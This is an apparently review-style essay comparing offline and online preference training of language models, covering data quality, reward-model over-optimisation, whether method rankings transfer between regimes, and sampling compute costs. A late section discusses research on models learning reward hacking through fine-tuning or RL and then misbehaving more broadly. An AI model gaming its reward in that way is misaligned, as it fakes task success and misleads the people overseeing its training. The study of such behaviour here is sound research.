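Two settings probably held GRPO back. Its rollouts stopped at 384 tokens, so a correct solution that ran longer could count as wrong, while DPO's solutions could run to 512 tokens with Qwen and 896 with Llama. Verma and Ravindran suspect that this limit is a key reason for GRPO's poor result. The groups were also very small, with only two rollouts per prompt. Even eight attempts at GRPO's temperature (the randomness of sampling) gave a mix of correct and incorrect solutions on only 23.3% of problems. Two attempts would give a mix less often, so most groups probably provided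 no learning signal. Using four rollouts per prompt added 1.6 points but took about twice the compute. Verma and Ravindran acknowledge that GRPO often uses 16, and that their configuration may not be fully optimised.

The online arm therefore had a larger compute budget but poor settings. The two arms also differ in both method and regime, because there was no online DPO run. Some of G2D's improvement may come from learning to finish within a token limit. In one of the paper's example pairs, the rejected solution stops before giving a final answer, so DPO on such pairs would favour solutions that finish within the limit.

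Verma and Ravindran attribute the benefit of the warm-up to more informative pairs, which come from problems the policy solves about half the time. Among the problems that supplied a pair, they measured the share with three to five correct solutions out of eight. This share rose only slightly, from 33.9% without a warm-up to a peak of 36.3% with K = 150. Across six values of K, its correlation with final accuracy was 0.37, well below the roughly 0.81 needed for significance at the 5% level with six points. At K = 700, the share was the second highest, but accuracy was 56.4%, almost the same as without a warm-up.

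The mechanism is clearer for Llama. The checker could not read the final answer in about 30% of the starting model's solutions, so the rejected solution in some pairs contained correct reasoning. GRPO taught the model to write its answers in a form the checker could read, which made the labels more reliable.

The full G2D method is better seen as a way to improve a stored dataset with a little online training than as an offline method, since its best results depend on online updates. The purely offline result is the K = 0 row, where DPO beat both GRPO runs on Qwen and one of the two on Llama. DeepMind's offline policies, by contrast, learned little from pairs generated at the end of a long online run. Verma and Ravindran's warm-ups were much shorter and probably left the policy closer to the starting model, which may be why the policy's responses were still useful.

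### Better stored data without online training

Some improvements to stored data need no online updates. When Verma and Ravindran replaced the hardest level of problems with an easier one, the share of problems that yielded a pair rose from 26% to 47%. Raising the sampling temperature also roughly doubled that share. Offline training that skips such steps may lag behind online training for reasons that have little to do with stale responses.

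*CroCo* sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the model it was about to train. A reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred one. The rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. *CroCo* then repeated the experiment with responses from a smaller model. Across seven languages, the average improvement in a 9-billion-parameter model fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. The researchers conclude that the gains require on-policy data, but a difference of 0.2 points is weak support for that claim.

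Selecting pairs by the reliability of their labels may help too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a small model learns to score responses from a limited set of human labels, then labels the remaining pairs. If its scores for the two responses in a pair differ by d, the pair gets a weight of

2 · ( σ(d) − 0.5 )

in the DPO loss. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives only 0.10, so doubtful labels have little influence. With human labels for 30% of the pairs, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy did better than one that used human labels for all of them. The labeller had only 125 million parameters. This comparison varies the labels on fixed pairs, so it shows how to strengthen offline training but not how close the result comes to online training.

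Developers can also paraphrase stored responses to resemble the model's own outputs while keeping them correct. Zhang, Feng and colleagues do this in *Beyond Online Sampling*, aiming to avoid both live sampling and a separate reward model.

### A loss adapted to old data

*Humanline* changes the loss instead. It draws on prospect theory, in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. The researchers argue that training should weight a model's outputs by how likely people perceive them to be. Samples from the current policy roughly follow those perceptions, but stored responses may not. The researchers also prove that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of a sampling rule based on the same theory. If they are right, a model trained with suitable clipping could learn from responses from any source.

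The method makes two changes to an existing loss such as DPO or GRPO. Every k updates, it replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy. It makes the copy after computing the loss but before applying the update, so the reference stays one update behind. It also clips each token's probability ratio (policy over reference model) to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the reference model gives it 0.01, clipping reduces the ratio from 10 to 4.48. A small change in the policy would leave the clipped value at 4.48, so this token no longer affects the update. Copying the policy into the reference model after the update would make the two models identical and set every ratio to 1, as in Meta's online mathematics run. *Humanline* reports worse results with this timing.

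They tested the method in chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and three losses: DPO, GRPO and KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad. With the standard losses, online training's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With the changed losses, offline training on responses from other models did about as well as standard online training. The moving reference model produced most of the improvement, but the offline runs also needed clipping to match standard online training. The same changes improved online training only slightly.

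The paper describes offline training as keeping the reference model frozen and online training as updating it along with the policy. The usual gap between the standard losses may therefore come partly from the reference model, as it may in Meta's mathematics experiments. This part of the gap could be large, since a moving reference model helped offline training so much here.

The main reported speed-up is for GRPO, where the modified offline version trained roughly six times faster than the online version. Online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as standard offline GRPO, while the modified version took about twice as long as the standard one. Online and offline training used the same number of examples, so the online run used more compute. However, the training times do not show how much compute it took to generate and score the stored responses.

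Tuning is harder to judge. For the changed losses, the learning rate or the limit on gradient size had to be multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 4, so the comparison is fair only if the online runs had a similar hyperparameter search.

The stored responses also had to be fairly probable under the starting model. Training on the quarter with the lowest average log-probability per token (−1.03 to −0.36, or a typical token probability of about 36% to 70%) gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. The method therefore reduces the need for on-policy data but doesn't remove it, which fits the emphasis on coverage in *The Importance of Online Data*.

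In the semi-online mathematics test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on rollouts refreshed every 64 updates. Standard GRPO did significantly worse at this interval than online, but the modified version caught up with online GRPO within 1,000 updates. After 1,600 updates, both scored 59.3%, with an error of 1.9 points, so a difference of a few points could have gone undetected. The modified version worked when the reference model was updated every 12 to 24 training updates, but updating it every time made the reward collapse.

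Equal performance doesn't confirm the theory about human perception. Updating the reference model to follow the policy and limiting extreme ratios could together stabilise learning from old data for reasons unrelated to how people judge probability. The mathematics result makes this explanation more plausible, because the reward there depends on correctness and formatting rather than human judgement.

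Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, address a different limitation of offline losses, which is that DPO needs pairs to cancel the constant Z(x). QRPO replaces a response's reward with its rank among samples from the reference model, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. These fractions are spread evenly for the reference model's own responses, so the constant has a known value:

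Z = β · ( e^(1/β) − 1 )

With QRPO, the policy can learn from one response and its reward. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO. Its stated baselines (DPO, REBEL and SimPO) can also train offline, so a lead over them shows that QRPO has a better offline loss, but not that it matches online training.

### Errors in the reward model

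Online training can fail when the policy exploits errors in the reward model. Suppose the reward model scores long answers slightly too high. In the first batch, the longer of two equally good responses tends to win, so the policy learns to write more. The next batch is longer on average, and its longest responses again tend to win. Eventually the policy writes responses unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become less and less reliable. In offline training, the same bias affects the labels, but the reward model doesn't score the policy's new, longer responses. Responses grew longer in Meta's online chat runs, which fits part of this pattern.

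*CroCo* gives this explanation for why offline DPO beat online DPO in Danish. On structured tasks such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points within 200 updates and kept the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

The online run sampled 16 responses per prompt instead of 64. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 16 responses is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The online policy therefore learned from weaker preferred responses. The researchers chose their DPO settings in a sweep but describe no separate sweep for online training. They call the result suggestive because it covers one language and one online method.

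They did not test whether exploitation of the reward model caused the difference. The flat online curve is only weak evidence for it, because over-optimisation typically produces an early improvement followed by a decline, and a policy that was learning very little would also produce a flat curve. The reward model was fairly strong, with 88.2% accuracy on a benchmark of preferences in 23 languages, but it could still have been exploited, since a model can rank ordinary responses well and score unusual ones inaccurately. A direct test would track both the reward and the Danish scores during training to see whether the reward kept rising while task performance did not.

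Offline training also over-optimises, even though no reward model scores its new responses. Tang and colleagues saw this in their experiments, and so did Guo and colleagues in summarisation. Avoiding a live reward model removes one cause of over-optimisation, but offline DPO can still over-optimise by moving probability to responses that nobody has judged.

The case for offline training is stronger when the online run's labels are clearly worse, as with Guo and colleagues' smallest annotator, although the offline policy in that comparison learned from human labels. Zhang, Zhou and Cai found that iterative DPO fell behind offline DPO when 45% of the original labels were wrong, but not when 30% were. A poor labeller can therefore make online training worse than offline training, but only if the labeller is quite poor.

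### The stage of training

The best source of responses may also change as a model learns. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* that on-policy data was three times as effective as stored data for Llama-3 but 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open chat model. If these ratios compare gains over the starting model, then where stored data added 10 points, on-policy data would add about 30 for Llama-3 and 4 for Zephyr.

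Sun and colleagues explain the difference by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first, the model is still learning the preferences and benefits from diverse responses. Its own responses may be too similar or too poor to teach it much, while a stored dataset can provide better ones. In the second, the model refines what it has learned and benefits more from high-quality responses, so on-policy data becomes more useful once its own responses are good. The researchers propose an algorithm for finding the boundary between the stages and test their account on five models with DPO and SLiC.

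This seems to conflict with the results of Tajwar and colleagues, who found that fresh responses helped most when the policy had to change a lot. Both findings can hold if the benefit of fresh responses depends on what the stored data contains. In their length tasks, the best responses were rare in the stored data, so the policy had to reach them through its own samples. A diverse dataset may already contain good responses that the policy would take a long time to find.

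If the two-stage account is right, developers should begin with stored data and switch to on-policy data later. G2D does the opposite, but it starts from instruction-tuned models that may already be past the first stage. In the summarisation experiments of Swamy and colleagues, starting online DPO from an offline DPO policy helped the smaller model but not the larger one. The ratios for Llama-3 and Zephyr could also change if one source of data received more tuning or more responses per prompt, so they are better evidence that the advantage can reverse than of its exact size.

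### Expensive environments

A web-search agent can make many calls to outside services in a single rollout. *OffSeeker* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO for 50 updates cost about $350 in search calls and took roughly 17 to 25 hours, at 20 to 30 minutes per update. Sampling many attempts at once also risked hitting the services' rate limits. Using a stored set of attempts avoids these problems during training and gives every researcher the same data, even after the web pages have changed.

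The team trained OffSeeker itself on 33,000 successful attempts at research tasks, followed by offline DPO. The closest competitor of the same size in its comparison is WebExplorer-8B, which other researchers trained with online RL:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker, offline DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
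| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks, which supports the claim that offline training can produce a competitive agent. But the two agents learned from different data, with unmatched budgets and tuning. The 50-update GRPO run was meant to measure costs and was too short to be a serious test of online training.

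OffSeeker gained most of its performance from SFT, and offline DPO then added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. Online RL added between 6.7 and 15.8 points to WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, on the four benchmarks with scores from before and after RL. It did much less for DeepDive-9B, which gained 3.0 and 0.7 points on two benchmarks and lost 0.6 on a third. These agents differ in size, data and starting point, so we can't tell from these figures what online RL would have added to OffSeeker.

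Offline training also has interaction costs. The OffSeeker paper lists the cost of search calls during training as zero, but agents searched the live web to produce its training data. At the average of 11.2 tool calls measured on the paper's tasks, 33,000 attempts would require about 370,000 calls. The saving is largest for later researchers, who can reuse the published attempts without repeating those searches.

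## Do offline rankings of methods, data and settings hold online?

To find out whether a ranking holds, researchers need to train at least two methods both offline and online and compare the results. Few studies do this. Most either compare offline and online training for a single method or rank many methods under only one of the two, so they can't show whether one method's lead over another changes.

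The few complete comparisons suggest that a method's lead can shrink online when it comes from fixing a weakness of stored data. For example, *Humanline*'s changes to DPO, KTO and GRPO improved offline training enough to match standard online training, but improved online training only slightly. The ranking therefore held online, but most of the lead disappeared.

### Losses trained both ways

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS with DPO, IPO and SLiC in both regimes. Their online procedure is the same for all three and differs only in the function that it applies to each pair, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* explains. *BPO* (2024), which proposes another online method, sets out the three losses. With m as the margin by which training has favoured the preferred response, they are, up to a constant factor:

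| Loss | Formula for one pair | Effect of a large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(β · m) | The push weakens but never stops |
| IPO | (β · m − 1/2)² | The push stops at m = 1/(2β), then reverses |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − β · m) | The push stops at m = 1/β |

With the same β, SLiC ignores a pair only once its margin reaches twice the one that IPO aims for.

In the human comparisons for summarisation, the online version's share of wins exceeded the offline version's by 56.0 percentage points for DPO, 61.1 for IPO and 69.8 for SLiC. SLiC therefore seems to benefit most from online training, possibly because offline SLiC runs out of stored pairs to learn from while online training keeps supplying new ones. The experiment does not test this explanation.

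These results do not rank DPO, IPO and SLiC, because they compare each online policy only with the offline policy trained with the same loss. SLiC may have been worse than the other two offline and matched them online, or matched them offline and beaten them online. Ranking the losses would require comparing them with each other, or with one common opponent, both offline and online.

Tang and colleagues also trained with two losses, IPO and best-of-2, both online and offline. On Chatbot Arena, the gap between online and offline training appeared with IPO but not with best-of-2, so on that dataset at least, the choice affected the two losses differently. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, instead summarises their result as a gap that persists for contrastive and non-contrastive losses.

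*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) compared DPO, IPO and SLiC offline on LLaVA 1.6-7B, a model that takes images and text. IPO scored 3.7 points higher than DPO on open-ended questions about images and 3.4 points higher on MMVet, a broader test, but 3.7 points lower on a measure of how many of the objects in a picture the model mentions. The researchers expect online IPO and SLiC to beat their offline versions, as online DPO does in the work of Guo and colleagues.

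That may be correct, but it would not show which loss is best online. IPO would lose its lead on the open-ended questions if DPO gained about 4 points more than IPO from online training.

### A reversal in image generation

The clearest reversal comes from image models. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. They trained it with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning on preferred images alone, each online and offline. Five automatic scorers then compared the trained models' images with those of the original model. The win rates, with averages added here, were:

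| Win rate in % | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline SFT | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Offline DPO | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| Online SFT | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 | 50.9 |
| Online DPO | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 | 74.9 |

In offline training, SFT beats DPO by 8 to 13 points on three scorers and is nearly level with it on the other two. In online training, DPO wins on all five. On average, DPO goes from 6.3 points behind to 24.0 points ahead, a shift of about 30 points. The paper's commentary obscures this reversal by describing offline SFT as weaker than preference-optimisation methods. It is weaker than the online methods, but not weaker than offline DPO.

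Most of the reversal comes from SFT, which lost about 20 points online while DPO gained about 10. To save time, the researchers generated the online training images in only 10 steps, and they consider many of those images low quality. SFT trains the model to copy the preferred image, so poor images make the model worse. DPO learns from the difference between two images, so it can still learn when both are poor.

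The experiment therefore changed both the quality and the freshness of the images. Generating the online images with more steps would show how much of the reversal remains when quality is closer to equal.

The labels also came from different sources, with people choosing the preferred images in the stored data and five scorers ranking the images in the online runs. For each prompt, the scorers ranked eight images, and the images with the best and worst average ranks formed a pair. The same scorers later evaluated the models, which probably inflated the results of online DPO. It also makes the poor result of online SFT more surprising, since SFT trained on the images that these scorers ranked best on average.

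The online ranking held on three sets of prompts and on a larger model, SDXL. There, online SFT won 38% to 43% of comparisons with the original model on average, and online DPO won 72% to 75%. The published offline comparison covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one set of prompts.

A language model could show a similar reversal if its own best responses were worse than those in a good dataset. Fine-tuning on the stored responses would then work better than fine-tuning on the model's own, while DPO could still learn from the contrast between the model's better and worse responses. This would matter less for a model whose own responses are already good.

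Hu and colleagues also give a reason why the choice between a logistic loss, like DPO's, and a squared loss, like IPO's, might depend on whether training is offline or online. The squared loss they examine assumes that labels are partly random. If people prefer response a to response b 70% of the time, a should be labelled the preferred response in about 70% of the pairs that contain both. Human labels in a stored dataset can vary in this way. An online system usually scores the responses and always labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, so its labels are far more consistent than the loss assumes.

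Replacing the logistic loss in the paper's own online method with a squared loss lowered its win rate on CLIP from 60.3% to 54.8%, and the paper reports a substantial drop overall. The paper does not describe the same test offline, so it is unclear whether the squared loss would be more competitive with human labels.

### Large comparisons within one regime

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on summarisation and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For each algorithm, it searched over three values for each of three settings, giving 27 combinations. The best performers included DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N cloning (which imitates the best of several responses) and REINFORCE (an older and simpler RL method).

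The version of DPO in this study collected new preferences during training, so its high rank is an online result. The study did not run offline DPO for comparison. The result is consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well.

The order of the top methods is also uncertain, because the win rates come from 200 prompts and a judge model that is about 70% accurate. If the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, a true 10-point difference between two algorithms appears as only 4 points. Each measured win rate has a sampling error of up to about 3.5 points, so chance could easily hide or reverse such a difference.

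The title of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) suggests that such near-ties are common, and a small interaction can reverse the ranking in one.

### One online method against several offline ones

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports about 240 training runs on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All methods used the same software, which removes a common source of unfair comparisons. The main online method was SGRPO, a version of GRPO that works token by token. The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

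| Method | Regime | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | Online | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| SFT | Offline | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| IPO | Offline | 52.2% | not reported |
| KTO | Offline | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | Offline | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | Offline | 38.7% | 26.7% |

SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.1 on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The methods are effectively tied on MATH, although Li treats their different order there as a change in ranking. With MATH's 5,000 problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, roughly the difference between the best and worst methods.

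The MATH result also doesn't rule out an advantage for online training on hard problems. None of these models trained on MATH, so the benchmark measures how well training on easier problems generalises. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on a large collection of mathematics problems, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO on Math500.

SGRPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO on GSM8K does not measure the gap between online and offline training either, because the two methods also use different losses. SGRPO learns from the scores of four rollouts per problem, while DPO learns from pairs that the model generated before training. The lead also depends heavily on the method used for comparison, and falls to 3.6 points against SFT. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, SGRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO.

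Another online method, GSPO, works on whole responses rather than individual tokens. It reached 39.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model after one pass through the data, 9.5 points below DPO. The choice of online method therefore determines whether online training looks much better than DPO, as with SGRPO, or much worse, as with GSPO.

Li also lists "Online DPO" among 20 variants of DPO. It scored 48.4%, compared with 49.8% for ordinary DPO in the same set of runs. But these runs took at most 27 minutes on one GPU, while SGRPO took about 84 minutes on two. "Online DPO" therefore probably trained on stored pairs like the other variants, and if so, its score doesn't measure the benefit of fresh responses.

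The paper's headline reversal in method rankings is between model sizes. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length, was the worst offline method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. The paper has no online runs above 1.5 billion parameters, so this reversal doesn't show whether offline rankings hold online.

The reversal across sizes depends partly on how answers are scored. In the main results, an answer counts only if it follows the expected format exactly. Under this rule, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.8% with SimPO and 83.9% with DPO. A more flexible scorer gave DPO 85.0%, IPO 83.1%, KTO 82.5%, SimPO 81.0% and SFT 80.3%, putting SimPO fourth of five. Under both scorers, SFT fell from first among the offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion, so strict formatting does not explain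 all of the change in ranking.

Developers who choose a method in small offline runs and then use it to train a large model online are changing both the model size and the training regime. Either change could alter the ranking of methods.

SimPO's settings may also have contributed to its poor scores with smaller models. Li used β = 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that target, the average log-probability per token must be 5 higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one, so a typical token in the preferred response must be about 148 times as probable as one in the rejected response. A larger β would have made the target much easier to reach.

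### Whether small differences between losses are detectable

Li concludes that the choice of loss changes accuracy by only about 1 point, because none of the 19 alternatives was significantly better than DPO in five runs each. The experiment could not detect an effect that small. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across runs. If an alternative varies as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

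The paper claims an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference. After its correction for 19 comparisons, that chance is closer to 1%, and a loss function would need a true advantage of nearly 8 points to be detected 80% of the time. ORPO, which combines a preference term with SFT, led DPO by 4.1 points, but this difference was not significant by the paper's standard.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the choice of loss can change scores by more than 1 point. In the main comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, all three IPO runs scored higher than all three DPO runs, by an average of 3.2 points. The reported variation is also hard to interpret. The paper reports that 12 of the 20 variants ended with identical training losses in all five runs, yet it gives a spread in accuracy for every variant, even though the models generated answers without random sampling.

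These experiments make a very large improvement over DPO unlikely for most of the variants at the tested settings. They don't show whether any variant leads by 2 or 3 points offline, and they provide no evidence on whether such a lead would hold online.

### Datasets and prompts

A ranking of datasets can change between offline and online training because the two use the same data differently. DPO trains the policy directly on the stored preference pairs, while PPO uses them to fit a reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) comes close to testing whether the ranking changes by comparing the two methods across a wide range of preference datasets.

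Spangher and colleagues summarise this research as showing that PPO can slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks. That does not show whether the best dataset for DPO is also the best for PPO. In an invented example, DPO scores 50 with dataset X and 54 with dataset Y, while PPO scores 55 with X and 53 with Y. PPO is 2 points better on average, but a developer who chose Y based on the DPO runs would have picked the worse dataset for PPO.

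There are reasons to expect the ranking of datasets to change online. DeepMind's experiments showed that offline DPO benefits when the stored responses resemble what the policy would write. A reward model mainly needs pairs from which it can learn to score the policy's responses correctly. Accurately labelled pairs written by a very different model could therefore be more useful to PPO than to DPO, if the reward model generalises well. But DPO and PPO also use different losses, so a change in the ranking could not be attributed to the regime alone.

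Filtering data may also help much more offline than online. Xu and colleagues improved offline DPO by 24 points by filtering their safety pairs. Their iterative DPO run already produced safe responses 99.7% of the time, so a similar filter could have added at most 0.3 points.

Choosing prompts by difficulty raises a related issue, because a problem is useful only if the attempts at it include both successes and failures. The chance of that with eight attempts depends on how often the policy solves the problem:

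| Policy's success rate on the problem | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 98% | 15% |

At the start of training, problems that the policy solves half the time are the most useful. As the policy improves, those problems may become too easy, while some that it almost never solved become useful. Offline training uses attempts from the starting model, so it favours problems of medium difficulty for that model. A long online run may benefit more from a set that includes harder problems.

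### The likelihood term and other settings

Some developers add a likelihood term to DPO:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y_w|x)

The extra term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response, weighted by λ. DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, and this term counters that effect.

Lanchantin and colleagues cite Pang and colleagues (2024), who found that adding this term helped iterative DPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues tried it with λ = 1 in their online and semi-online mathematics runs, it improved neither the validation reward nor entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are. They explain that the preferred responses did not lose much probability in these runs, so the term had little to correct.

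The source of the responses partly explains why. In offline training, the same preferred response stays in the dataset while the policy changes, so its probability can fall a long way. In online training, the current policy generates the preferred response, so that response usually has a fairly high probability. If a type of response becomes improbable, the policy stops generating it, and other responses replace it in the training data.

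An online run records the log-probability of new responses at each update, so the average can stay high even if earlier preferred responses have become much less probable. Entropy also fell sharply in these runs, so the policy was giving its own tokens higher probabilities on average. Measuring offline and online training on the same fixed set of responses would show whether online training prevents the decline or only replaces the affected responses.

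The likelihood term may therefore be useful when responses are stored or rarely refreshed, and unnecessary when they are refreshed often. The evidence is indirect, because Pang and colleagues used iterative rather than fully offline training, and Lanchantin and colleagues do not report adding the term to their offline run. They also report only one value of λ for these experiments.

Dividing the term by response length can also cause a problem, because it raises the probability of short responses more than long ones. In offline training this bias acts on a fixed set of responses, but in online training it could make the next batch shorter and then act on that batch too. Lanchantin and colleagues saw response lengths collapse in some online mathematics runs, so even a small bias toward short responses could be risky there.

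Freezing the reference model worked in their offline mathematics run but not online, which is more direct evidence that a setting can fail to transfer. In reviewing earlier work, they also note that semi-online DPO could outperform online DPO in *BPO* when the reference model was refreshed more often. The best way to handle the reference model may therefore depend on s, and a comparison that fixes the method in advance could favour one regime.

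The best values for other settings can change even when the regime stays the same. For DPO on summarisation, Spangher and colleagues found that the best weight for the KL penalty was 0.05, the lowest value they tried, with a rule-based reward and 0.30, the highest, with a learned reward model. Picking the best of 27 combinations partly selects for lucky runs, so the true difference may be smaller. Still, a setting that depends on the reward may also depend on the regime, which supports the Apertus developers' decision to repeat their sweep for online DPO.

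### Reward hacking learned in two ways

Safety researchers face the same question when they use supervised training to study behaviour that might arise in reinforcement learning (RL). One such behaviour is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking, while Anthropic's November 2025 study examined models that learned it during RL. Both found that the models also began to misbehave in ways beyond the hacks they had learned.

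The similarity suggests that fixed examples can reproduce at least part of what happens in RL. But the two studies used different models, tasks and tests, so this is not a controlled comparison. The training objectives also differ, in addition to the regime. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate every example, whereas RL strengthens only the hacks that the model tries and that earn a reward. The models may therefore learn different hacks or use them at different rates.

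For a closer comparison, researchers would save the hacking responses from an RL run, fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on them, and give it and the RL-trained model the same tests. If the fine-tuned model misbehaved less, the cause could be either the loss or the order and freshness of the responses. DeepMind's replay test could help separate these causes because it changes only the order, keeping the responses and the loss the same.

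## What does sampling cost in online training?

Few researchers train several methods both offline and online, partly because every online run has to generate its own responses. In most recent measurements, generation takes more than half of the online training time, and in some over 90%. But generating an offline dataset takes as many calculations as generating the same responses online. Offline training takes less computing time mainly because researchers can use each response many times and generate responses in a way that suits the hardware.

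### Why generating responses is slow

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. A GPU that reads 4 terabytes per second, roughly the speed of recent data-centre chips, takes 4 milliseconds to read the parameters, so a 1,000-token response takes at least 4 seconds. The calculations for each token take only about 0.016 milliseconds, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting for data.

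Generating many responses together uses the hardware better because the chip can use the parameters for the whole batch each time it reads them. In this example, the chip could handle about 250 responses before the calculations took as long as the reading. Each response also needs memory for its own intermediate results, which grow with every token. Training is faster per token than generation because the responses already exist, so the chip can process all their tokens in parallel.

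Batches also shrink as the shorter responses finish. In a synchronous system, which alternates between generating and training, the next update cannot start until the longest response is complete. In *RollPacker* (2025), three-quarters of the responses from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the limit of 16,000. Even if only one response in 1,000 is very long, about 64% of batches of 1,024 responses will contain at least one and be delayed by it.

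In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first GPU to finish its share of a batch was idle for about 76% of the generation phase. Moving unfinished responses to idle GPUs can help, but *TAILROLL* (2026) points out that a step always takes at least as long as generating its longest response. A lower limit on response length shortens the wait but may cut off correct solutions, as probably happened in Verma and Ravindran's GRPO runs.

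### Generation's share of training time

*SRT* (2026) measured the share for a small model, averaged over four RL algorithms. The other measurements come from the systems above:

| Source | Setting | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|
| *SRT* | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 65% |
| *RollPacker* | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters, up to 16,000 tokens | About 70% |
| *TAILROLL* | Several tasks, from shorter to longer responses | 50% to 76% |
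| *History Rhymes* | Code, up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
| *History Rhymes* | Mathematics, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Limit of 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

The share depends heavily on response length, which can change during a run. In *History Rhymes*, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, so a measurement from early in training would have understated the share. All four papers propose ways to speed up generation, which gives their researchers a reason to study workloads where it is slow.

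With short responses, training can take longer than generation. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts. Training on three GPUs took twice as long as generating on one, so generation accounted for about a seventh of the active GPU time. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes sampling from the current policy as requiring relatively few resources. However, its comparison is with older kinds of RL, where collecting data means acting in a resource-intensive environment, and not with training the model.

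### Counting the operations

Counting operations measures the amount of calculation, regardless of how efficiently the hardware performs it. By a common rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations for each token it processes or generates, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, because calculating how to change the parameters takes another 4N.

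Suppose that online DPO samples eight responses of 1,000 tokens to each prompt, scores them with a reward model as large as the policy, and trains on the best and the worst. One prompt then costs:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Generate eight responses | 8 × 1,000 × 2N | 16,000N |
| Score them | 8 × 1,000 × 2N | 16,000N |
| Train on one pair | 2 × 1,000 × 6N | 12,000N |
| Compute the pair's probabilities under the reference model | 2 × 1,000 × 2N | 4,000N |
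| Total | | 48,000N |

Offline training on the model's own responses involves the same four steps. If the run passes through the data once, it also costs 48,000N per prompt. The costs differ only when researchers use the data again. Generation, scoring and the reference probabilities together cost 36,000N, and with a frozen reference model they only have to be paid for once:

| Total cost per prompt | Offline | Online |
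|---|---|---|
| One run, one pass | 48,000N | 48,000N |
| One run, three passes | 72,000N | 144,000N |
| Ten runs of one pass each, sharing one dataset offline | 156,000N | 480,000N |

Three offline passes therefore take 24,000N each on average, half as much compute as online passes. When ten runs share the dataset, the offline total is about a third of the online total. Adding more runs can never bring it below a quarter, because each run still has to train on the pairs. The ten runs can test different losses or values of β, but they must start from the same model to share the reference probabilities. If each starts from a different model, the offline total rises to 192,000N, and most of the runs train on responses that their own starting model didn't generate.

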